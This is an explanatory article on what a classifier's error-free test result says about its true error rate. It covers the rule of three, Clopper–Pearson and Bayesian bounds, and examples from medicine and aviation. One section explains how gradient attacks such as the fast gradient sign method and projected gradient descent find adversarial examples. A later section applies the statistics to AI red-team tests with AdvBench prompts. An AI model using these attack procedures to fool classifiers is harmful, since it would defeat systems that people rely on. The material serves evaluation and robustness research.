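# What a test with no errors shows about a classifier's true error rate

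## Test error, true error and inputs found by search

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters, malware scanners and programs that name the animal in a photograph are all classifiers. Many are neural networks, functions with many adjustable weights that a training procedure tunes on examples with known labels. Developers judge a trained classifier mainly by counting its mistakes on examples that weren't used in training. On some standard tests, classifiers now make almost no mistakes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, which is about 13 mistakes in 10,000 images.

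A classifier that makes no errors on a test can still make errors on other inputs. A random test can miss rare errors, and researchers who search for errors often find them very close to inputs that the classifier gets right. Both can happen because the probability of an error on a random input is different from the distance between a correctly classified input and the nearest error.

### The true error rate and the test error

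Suppose a classifier labels pictures as pandas or wombats, the pair of animals used in Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025). Its developers test it on 1,000 new pictures, and it labels every one correctly.

Suppose those pictures came from the cameras of one zoo. The input distribution is the probability rule by which that source produces pictures with their correct labels. It determines, for example, how often a close-up or a picture taken at dusk turns up. Nobody can write this rule down for real photographs, but it depends on choices people make. Petersen and Zech illustrate this with a table of coffee ratings whose compilers may have avoided the cheapest coffees. If they did, cheap coffee would be missing from the distribution, and a good score on data drawn from it would be no evidence about cheap coffee.

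The true error rate is the probability that the classifier is wrong on a fresh input from a stated distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, writes it as Pr(c(x) ≠ y), where c is the classifier and the input x and its label y come from the distribution D. Since D is unknown, nobody can observe the true error rate directly. The developers can observe the test error, the fraction of a finite test set that the classifier gets wrong, which here is 0/1,000.

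The link between test error and true error depends on the assumption that the test inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that each comes from the same distribution, without influence from the others. Each test picture then behaves like the flip of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability p, the true error rate. The number of errors in n pictures follows the binomial distribution, and the test error equals p on average. A thousand frames from one video of one panda would violate the assumption, because a classifier that gets the first frame right will probably get the rest right too. Langford calls independence the only assumption in this model that nobody can verify, and Petersen and Zech warn that it typically fails in practice.

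The developers must also keep the test pictures out of training, because a classifier adapts to the samples it is built on. *Supervised Classification* (2017) calls it a major and still common mistake to build a classifier on all the available samples and then estimate its error on those same samples.

Even when these conditions hold, the test error is only an estimate of the true error rate p. If the same classifier is tested repeatedly on n examples, its test errors scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that this cannot exceed √(0.25/n), so about 2,500 test examples are enough to reduce the standard deviation to 0.01. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many examples.

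The difference between an estimate of 0 and a rate of 0 is easiest to see with a very small test. With a single test picture, as *Supervised Classification* points out, the estimate is always either 0 or 1, whatever the true rate is. A classifier that errs on a third of all pictures gets a "perfect" score two times out of three. Larger tests weaken this effect without removing it. The chance that a classifier with true error rate p gets through 1,000 i.i.d. pictures without a mistake is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which works out as follows:

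| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.004% |
| 0.1% | about 37% |
| 0.01% | about 90% |
| 0 | 100% |

So the panda classifier's clean record is strong evidence against a true error rate of 1%. It is hardly any evidence for choosing 0 over 0.01%. (The usual 95% upper bound after n clean trials is about 3/n, here 0.3%.)

Many people compute error bars for a test result by using the test error in place of the true error rate, p, in the standard deviation formula. If a classifier makes no errors on a thousand pictures, this gives 0 ± 0, which implies certainty that its true error rate is zero. Langford objects that the interval should never have zero width after a finite test. The method approximates the binomial distribution with a bell curve, and the two have very different shapes when the error rate is near zero.

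### How large the error set is, and how near

The error set, E, is the set of all inputs the classifier gets wrong, whether or not any test has found them. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and pictures that look alike are usually close together. The classifier divides this space into a panda region and a wombat region. E is the part of the space where the classifier's label differs from the correct one, meaning the label a person would give. Petersen and Zech represent the correct labels by a "ground-truth classifier", which also has a third answer for pictures that show neither animal, such as pure static.

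In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) measure E, the set of misclassified inputs, in two ways. The first, μ(E), is the probability that a random input falls in E, which is the true error rate. The second, d(E), is the average straight-line distance from a random input to the closest misclassified input. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

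Even on a flat surface, error sets with the same μ(E) can be at very different average distances from a random input. Suppose the inputs are the points of a square tabletop, one metre on each side, and all points are equally likely. If the error set is a patch one centimetre square in one corner, it covers a ten-thousandth of the table, so μ(E) is 0.0001, and the average distance from a random point to the patch is about 75 centimetres. If the error set is instead a hundred parallel lines across the table, a centimetre apart and each a thousandth of a millimetre wide, μ(E) is still 0.0001. But no point is more than about half a centimetre from a line, and the average distance is a quarter of a centimetre.

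A test of 1,000 random points misses the patch about nine times in ten and misses the lines exactly as often. The error count therefore can't distinguish the two tables, although their values of d(E) differ by a factor of 300. Making the lines even thinner could make μ(E) arbitrarily small while leaving d(E) almost unchanged.

μ(E) can be exactly zero even when errors lie close to every input. Petersen and Zech construct such a case, and a version of it can be drawn in two dimensions. Suppose that all real inputs lie on a horizontal line from −1 to 1, with wombats to the left of zero and pandas to the right. The vertical direction represents a change that never occurs in the source's pictures and does not alter the animal, such as a faint pattern of static. The ideal boundary between the classes is vertical, but the classifier has learned a nearly flat one that passes through zero and rises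 one unit for every ten it runs sideways. The classifier labels every point on the line correctly, so no test drawn from this distribution could reveal an error. Yet a panda at position 0.5 needs to move only 0.05 off the line to cross the boundary and be labelled a wombat, and no input on the line is more than 0.1 from an error.

Whether errors of this kind matter depends on who supplies the inputs. The zoo's cameras will never produce images that cause them, but someone with an image editor can.

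### Adversarial examples and how an attack finds them

An adversarial example is a misclassified input that someone finds by deliberate search, usually close to a correctly classified one. In Petersen and Zech's formal definition, the new input x′ lies within a small distance δ of the original x, both belong to the same true class, and the classifier labels x correctly and x′ incorrectly. An attack is a procedure that searches for such inputs.

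The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took image classifiers that performed well on ordinary tests and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a wrong label. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see. In one set of examples, the network labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon, which is fair for deep networks, but security researchers were also working on the same problem for other classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they reposted in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used a similar search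 to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

Szegedy and colleagues also compared random noise with changes found by search, using a small digit-recognition network that made no errors on its training images. The changes found by search averaged 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black to white is 1, and made the network misclassify all of those images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors.

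The search uses gradients, as training does. The loss is a number that is high when a network's output fits the correct label badly. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

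Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step is often enough to cause an error. Their fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. A very simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the ordinary images and 99% on images altered with ε at 0.25. A change of that size is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

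A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are 784 pixels and all the weights have the same size, w. If every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, the total shifts by 784εw. If each pixel moves by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only √784 = 28 times εw. The search therefore shifts the total 28 times as far as random noise of the same size, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to show a similar effect.

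Projected gradient descent is the many-step version, and it has become a standard attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

where L is the loss, ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the pixels, α the step size and Π the projection. For the panda classifier, the procedure runs as follows:

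1. Start from a correctly labelled panda picture, or from a random point very near it.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the picture has now strayed outside the permitted changes (for instance, if some pixel differs from the original by more than ε), move it back to the nearest permitted picture. This is the projection.
4. Repeat until the label flips to "wombat" or the steps run out.

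A successful attack proves that the classifier makes an error, because anyone can check that it gets the altered picture wrong. It also shows that the nearest error is no farther from the original picture than the one the attack found. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that there is no error to find, because, as Biggio and colleagues note, the descent can get stuck in a flat region before it reaches the other class. Restarting from many random points helps. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times on individual images, the final losses were very close together. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based searches would not do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

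Researchers disagreed from the start about what the error set of a real network looks like. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples have extremely low probability and yet are "dense (much like the rational numbers)". There is a fraction as close as you like to any point on the number line, but a point picked at random has probability zero of being one. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this picture. When they kept moving an image in the gradient's direction, the network gave the wrong label over a wide, unbroken range, which suggests broad regions of error that begin close to the data.

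On one artificial task, Gilmer and colleagues changed the projection step so that the search could visit only inputs that the distribution can generate. The search still found errors in a network that had classified 20 million random samples without a mistake. The conflict between tests and attacks on this task therefore can't be explained by attacks reaching inputs that the distribution never produces, as they do in the example of the tilted boundary.

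A tester who draws inputs at random can find no errors, while another who starts from the same kind of inputs and searches can find an error close to nearly every one of them. Both results are correct, because the first concerns μ(E) and the second concerns d(E).

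## The upper bound that zero errors give

The panda classifier made no errors on 1,000 pictures, which would be very unlikely if its true error rate were 1% but likely if it were 0.01%. The upper confidence bound lies between these two rates, at the point where a test with no errors becomes too improbable to accept. Someone has to choose that probability threshold beforehand.

### Deriving the bound

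1. A classifier with true error rate p gets all n i.i.d. inputs right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Choose a small probability, α, as the limit of what is too improbable. The usual choice is 0.05, which gives a 95% bound.
3. Find the rate at which a clean test has exactly this probability, by setting (1 − p)ⁿ = α.
4. Solve for p. The bound is p_U = 1 − α^(1/n).

The probability of a test with no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls as p rises, so it is below α at every error rate above p_U. For the panda classifier, with n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.2991%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has the side effect doctors are watching for.

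Taking logarithms in step 3 gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln α. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p_U ≈ ln(1/α)/n. Since ln 20 ≈ 2.996 and ln 100 ≈ 4.605, the bound is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. The 95% approximation is called the rule of three.

| Clean inputs, n | 3/n | Exact 95% bound | Exact 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.50% | 14.2% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.994% | 1.52% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02995% | 0.0460% |
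| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0002996% | 0.000461% |

A classifier with error rate p makes np errors on average in a test of n inputs, and for small p its chance of making none is about e^(−np). The number three in the bound comes from this formula, because the chance is about 5% when np = 3. When np = 1, the chance is 1/e, or about 37%, so a classifier with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 makes no errors in more than a third of tests of 10,000 inputs.

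### The rule of three in medicine

The rule became popular among doctors, who often have to judge a treatment that has not yet harmed anyone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The 1983 article's examples included a surgeon with a perfect record so far and an airline that had never had a fatality.

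Their main example, as Winkler and colleagues retell it, is about a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make a scan clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A group of 167 patients given the old agent would also have no serious reactions about 78% of the time, so the report is hardly any evidence that the new one is safer. Bringing the bound down to the old agent's risk would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

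Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. They recommended it for series of more than 30 patients.

When n is small, 3/n is noticeably too high. At n = 3 it gives 100%, where the exact bound is 63%, and at n = 2 it gives an impossible 150%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002) includes Browne's figures for the excess, which are 20% or more for n below 9, 7.8% at n = 20 and about 2% at n = 80. The error is always on the cautious side, because −ln(1 − p) is larger than p. In 1997, Jovanovic and Levy used a Bayesian method to derive the variant 3/(n + 1), which lowers the excess at n = 20 to under 3%. Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7),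 which is within about 1% of the exact bound from n = 3 upwards.

Browne wanted a formula that people could remember, since few non-statisticians know the exact one, but misstated the exact one as 1 − 0.95^(1/n). Winkler replied that it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 1,000 inputs with no errors, the wrong formula gives 0.005%, the error rate at which a test has a 95% chance of showing no errors, while the right one gives 0.3%. Winkler thought that anyone with a computer didn't need such shortcuts. Classifier tests usually have hundreds of inputs or more, so 3/n and the exact formula give almost the same result.

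### One error, two errors and the two-sided convention

The zero-error bound is a special case of a method for any number of errors. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, showed how to find limits for a proportion from a random sample. For a test with k errors, their upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer errors would have probability α. With k = 0, "k or fewer" means none, and the condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = α again. With k = 1 it becomes

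(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = α

which has no equally simple solution, so people leave it to software. The lower limit works the other way round: it is the rate at which k or more errors would have probability α. In a large test, the one-sided 95% limits are approximately as follows.

| Errors in the test | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00/n |
| 1 | 0.051/n | 4.74/n |
| 2 | 0.355/n | 6.30/n |

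If the panda classifier had made one mistake on its 1,000 pictures, its upper bound would therefore have risen only modestly, from 0.30% to 0.47%. Two mistakes would have raised it to 0.63%.

Many published intervals are two-sided. They give both a lower and an upper limit, and divide α equally between them. At 95% the upper limit satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, and since ln 40 is 3.69, the bound is about 3.7/n. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, uses this convention and gets 3.6% for zero events in 100 cases, where the one-sided bound is 3.0%. People sometimes confuse the two. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a study of a device for hospital patients, uses 3/n as a two-sided 95% limit and calls it conservative, but the two-sided limit is about 23% higher.

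Switching from a two-sided interval to the smaller one-sided upper limit after seeing a clean test breaks the confidence guarantee, even though the lower limit is 0 either way. An MIT course handout, *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015), gives an example with 20 trials and a 99% interval. The switch lowers the upper limit for zero errors from 0.2327 to 0.2057. If the true rate is just above 0.2057, the interval misses it in the 1% of tests that are clean and in another 0.3% with so many errors that the lower limit is above the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only 98.7% of the time. Developers who care only about an upper bound can use 3/n, but they have to choose it before they see the result.

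The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the test error, fails much more badly, because it shrinks to [0, 0] when the test has no errors. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) computed error bars for language models on a benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, and some of the textbook intervals had zero width. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the exact two-sided upper limit on its error rate is 17%.

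The Clopper–Pearson method avoids this collapse by calculating how often each candidate error rate would produce a test with no errors. Wilson's 1927 method also checks each candidate rate, but it uses the bell curve with the spread for that rate, √(p(1 − p)/n). When a test has no errors, Wilson's 95% upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is above zero, so the bell curve alone does not cause the collapse.

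Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval contains the true rate. For any fixed test size, this share falls to 0 as the true rate approaches 0, because nearly every test then has no errors and gives the interval [0, 0]. A larger test does not always raise the share. At a true rate of 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 inputs but only 79.2% of the time with 592. When a test has exactly one error, the extra input moves the interval's upper end from just above 0.5% to just below it, so the interval now misses the true rate in these tests, which are about 15% of the total.

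Statisticians disagree about the best replacement. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that an exact interval such as Clopper–Pearson contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, which is why some regulators insist on one, but that it also has drawbacks. Bowyer and colleagues find it too wide in general and prefer Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The choice matters little for a large test with no errors, because the two-sided limits are 3.7/n by Clopper–Pearson and 3.8/n by Wilson.

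### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how often the rule gives a correct bound over many tests. Suppose developers repeatedly test a classifier on 1,000 fresh inputs and compute the one-sided bound from the number of errors in each test. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the bound is never too low, because even a test with no errors gives a bound of 0.3%. If the true rate is 0.4%, a test with no errors gives a bound that is too low, but only 1.8% of tests have no errors, and a single error raises the bound to 0.47%. Whatever the true rate, the bound falls below it in at most 5% of tests.

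The 95% describes how often the rule gives true bounds across many tests, not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound from one particular test. If 10,000 classifiers all have a true error rate of exactly 1% and each is tested on 300 inputs, about 490 of them will make no errors. The rule gives each of these a bound of 0.994%, which is false. The others make at least one error and get bounds above 1.5%, which are true. Only 4.9% of all the bounds are false, within the 5% that the rule allows, but the rule is wrong about every classifier that made no errors. If all 10,000 had a true rate of 0.1% instead, about 7,400 would make no errors and every bound would be true. How often the bound is true after a test with no errors depends on which classifiers people test, and the test result contains no information about that.

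Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call the mistaken reading the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". They illustrate it with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger than the second, the interval contains every number, and otherwise it contains none. Before the measurements are made, the interval has a 50% chance of containing the true average, so it is a valid 50% confidence interval. Afterwards, anyone can see whether it contains the average. Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory of confidence intervals in 1937, asked whether a computed interval has the stated probability of containing the true value, and wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative". Neyman thought that a user of the method decides to act as if the interval were right, knowing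 that this policy will rarely fail.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that a reported interval either contains the true value or does not, and that assigning a probability to this requires further assumptions in the form of a prior distribution. The wrong reading is so natural that it appears even in attempts to correct it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how people understand these terms, found questionable readings among the statements that the studies treated as correct.

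Eddings pointed out in the 2002 exchange that the bound does have one meaning that concerns only the test at hand. A clean test has probability 1 if the true rate is 0 and probability 0.05 if the true rate equals the exact 95% bound, so the result is 20 times as likely under a rate of 0 as under the bound. It is even less likely under rates above the bound. Under rates far below the bound, it is almost as likely as under a rate of 0. For example, if the true rate is one hundredth of 1/n, a clean test has a probability of 99%.

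### Why the lower limit stays at zero

After a test with no errors, the interval for the true error rate starts at 0, however large the test. A classifier with a true rate of 0 would always produce this result, so the result cannot be evidence against that rate. A lower limit above 0 would exclude the rate that fits the result best.

The test can't confirm that the rate is 0 either, because other rates fit nearly as well. A classifier with a true rate of 10⁻¹², or one error in a trillion, would classify a million inputs without an error 99.9999% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing even one error from it would require about three trillion correctly labelled inputs, which would take a person 95,000 years to label at one per second. If the classifier made no errors on those inputs, a true rate of 10⁻¹³ would still be plausible.

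A single error shows that the true error rate is above 0, because a classifier with a true rate of 0 has no chance of making an error on a random input. The lower limit then rises from 0 to only 0.051/n.

This asymmetry affects any scheme that grades systems by their confidence intervals. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, tests whether decision rules that promise a violation rate of at most 5% keep that promise. It sorts 190 evaluations by their two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals. A promise counts as kept if the upper limit is at most 5%, as broken if the lower limit is above 5%, and as undetermined otherwise. If an evaluation finds no violations, the promise can therefore never count as broken. It counts as undetermined with up to 71 trials and as kept with 72 or more.

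### How many clean inputs a target rate takes

Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α for n instead of p gives the size of clean test that brings the bound down to a chosen target rate, p₀:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p₀) ≈ ln(1/α)/p₀

At 95% this is about 3/p₀.

| Target rate | Clean inputs needed at 95% | Clean inputs needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

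Making the target error rate ten times lower requires ten times as many inputs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. A modest target can require very few inputs. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If doctors add a protective treatment and none of seven patients loses hearing, they can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

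These sample sizes are sufficient only if no errors occur, and some may. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients, enough to put an upper bound of 2.4 per 1,000 on the rate of liver problems if none occurred. But the researchers expected about 16 cases from other causes, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not received the drug.

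A classifier whose true error rate is exactly the 0.01% target has only a 5% chance of passing the test by making no errors on 30,000 inputs. A classifier with a tenth of that error rate passes about 74% of the time, and one with a hundredth passes about 97%. Developers who want to demonstrate a rate of 0.01% therefore need either a classifier whose error rate is well below 0.01% or a larger test that allows a few errors.

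If a classifier made no errors on 10,000 of MNIST's handwritten digits, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate would still be 0.03%. Gilmer and colleagues drew 20 million clean samples on their artificial task, which lowers the bound to 0.000015%. Lowering it by another factor of ten would have taken 200 million samples.

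## From a bound to beliefs and future failures

After 1,000 inputs without an error, a developer can report a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the true error rate, p. To state the probability that p is below 0.3%, the developer also needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each error rate was before the test. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior plausibility of each rate by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no errors in n inputs at that rate, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior distribution. People with different priors often end up with different posteriors after a test with no errors, though they usually end up with similar ones after a test with many.

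### Neutral priors and informed ones

Statisticians often describe beliefs about an error rate with a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b). Multiplying the density by (1 − p)ⁿ adds n to the second exponent, so n clean inputs turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b + n). The prior therefore works like an earlier test with errors on a of a + b inputs.

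Two priors are common among people who want to assume as little as possible. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives equal weight to all error rates from 0 to 1. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. After n clean inputs, the uniform prior gives a 95% bound of about 3/n, almost the same as the confidence bound, and a posterior mean of 1/(n + 2). The Jeffreys prior gives a bound of about 1.9/n and a mean of 0.5/(n + 1). The first mean is about twice the second, and a larger clean test does not reduce that ratio.

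Winkler and colleagues use this disagreement to argue against neutral priors. The bound after the same clean test can be made arbitrarily close to 0 by shrinking both a and b towards 0, so an analysis with a "noninformative" prior can't count as objective. These symmetric priors also place half of their probability on rates above 50%, which no doctor would believe about the contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients.

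For that agent, they propose a prior based on what doctors knew. Its mean is the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and it gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these two judgements is Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 patients, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% bound is 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three. When they varied the prior's strength but kept its mean fixed, the bound never exceeded 0.4%.

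Most of that reduction comes from the prior. Beta(0.042, 27.96) puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million before anyone has seen a patient, and neither of the two judgements implies this. A doctor who agreed with both judgements could reasonably choose a distribution with a different shape and get a different answer. There is still a case for using real information, because the uniform prior also assumes a particular shape, which is less believable.

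Winkler and colleagues also show that an upper bound on an error rate is not always the cautious choice. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. Her chance of being ill comes out just under 2% if the false-positive rate is set to the rule-of-three bound, 3/13,000, and 100% if it is set to the observed rate of 0. After consulting medical experts, Winkler and colleagues chose a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate, which gives a posterior mean of 1/14,000 and a 5.3% chance that she was ill. A higher false-positive rate makes illness look less likely after a positive result, so the upper bound understated the danger to Casey.

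### Belief that the rate is exactly zero

Under a beta prior, the probability that p is exactly 0 is zero both before and after the test, however many inputs the classifier gets right. A person can come to believe that the classifier is perfect only if they gave that possibility some probability before the test.

Suppose the prior odds of p = 0 against p > 0 are O, and that all rates are equally plausible if p is above 0. A perfect classifier always passes the test. An imperfect one passes with an average probability of

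∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

so the clean test multiplies the odds by n + 1, and the posterior odds are O(n + 1). Someone who starts with even odds reaches 1,001 to 1 after 1,000 clean inputs. Someone who starts at 1 to 1,000 reaches roughly even odds, and someone who starts at zero stays there.

The factor of n + 1 is so large because the uniform prior puts 99% of its probability on error rates above 1%, and a test of 1,000 inputs with no errors rules out nearly all of these. With a Jeffreys prior for the imperfect classifiers, the factor is about √(πn), or 56 for 1,000 inputs. With Beta(1, 999), whose mean is an error rate of 0.1%, it is only 2. If the only alternative to perfection is an error rate of one in a million, the factor is 1.001.

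The uniform version can be badly misleading. For the network that classified 20 million samples of an artificial task without a mistake, it would have turned prior odds of 1 to 1 into odds of 20 million to 1 in favour of perfection. But a search found errors among inputs that the distribution can generate, and the network also misclassifies a small region around such an error, so its true error rate was above zero.

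Prior belief in perfection can be sound if it rests on evidence other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that proofs and other work to prevent or remove bugs are evidence that a program has no faults at all, but not direct evidence for any particular non-zero failure rate. This reasoning suits a short program with a precise specification better than an image classifier, since nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a panda. A classifier with a true error rate of zero could still make errors on inputs that the distribution never produces, as with the tilted boundary between pandas and wombats.

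### What to expect from the next uses

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace derived what is now called the rule of succession, which gives the probability of an outcome on the next trial under a uniform prior. After n inputs with no errors, the probability of an error on the next one is 1/(n + 2). Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. If the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, the odds that it will rise tomorrow are about 1.8 million to 1. He added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands why the sun rises. Winkler and colleagues make the same argument for informed priors.

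Under the uniform prior, a classifier that has made no errors on n inputs has probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of making none on the next m. If m equals n, this is almost exactly one half when n is large. A classifier that has made no errors on 1,000 inputs therefore has about an even chance of making none on the next 1,000, and the same is true for 20 million.

A classifier usually handles far more inputs in deployment than in testing. After a test of 1,000 inputs with no errors, the 95% bound of 0.3% allows about 3,000 errors in a million uses, if those uses come from the same distribution as the test. The forecasts below start from this same test result.

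| Prior | 95% bound | Expected errors in the next million uses | Chance that the next 1,000 are clean | Chance that the next million are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.30% | 998 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys | 0.19% | 500 | 71% | 3% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.15% | 500 | 67% | 0.2% |
| Half on p = 0, the rest uniform | 0 | 1 | 99.95% | 99.9% |

The first three priors give error counts that differ by a factor of two, but all three make a million uses without an error very unlikely, while the last makes it almost certain. The test can't settle which is right, because a classifier with an error rate of one in 100,000 would pass it 99% of the time and then make about ten errors in a million uses.

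### Comparing two candidate rates

Sometimes a developer only wants to know whether a new version has half the error rate of the old one. This requires no full prior. The likelihood ratio divides the chance of a clean test under one rate, p₁, by its chance under the other, p₀:

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A test with no errors multiplies the odds of p₁ against p₀ by Λ, so when Λ is near 1, the test hardly changes those odds.

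*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to tests in which people try to get an AI model to produce harmful output. Kaur works for APIsec, a security company, but anyone can check the arithmetic. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the model's rate of harmful output is either 0.001 or 0.0005, a test with no harmful outputs is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%.

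The same 520 prompts are far more informative about common failures. When the two rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.073, so a test with no harmful outputs lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. One harmful output would still favour the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five on average. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful output favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

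Kaur also derives how much evidence a decision needs. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, a test with no errors must shift the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. With an acceptable error rate (p₀) of 0.5% and an unacceptable rate (p₁) of 1%, that takes 915 prompts without an error. It takes 9,204 if both rates are ten times lower and 92,097 if they are a hundred times lower. Someone has to choose both rates before the required number of prompts can be calculated.

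### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years.

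They derive the same even odds as the rule of succession, so an observer with no prior belief should give a program that has run for t hours without failing a 50% chance of running for another t hours. The program would have to run for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without failing to have an even chance of surviving another billion. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially believe that before testing.

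Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reach the same conclusion from classical statistics. They consider a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was this low, they would have to run the copies for about three times as long without a failure.

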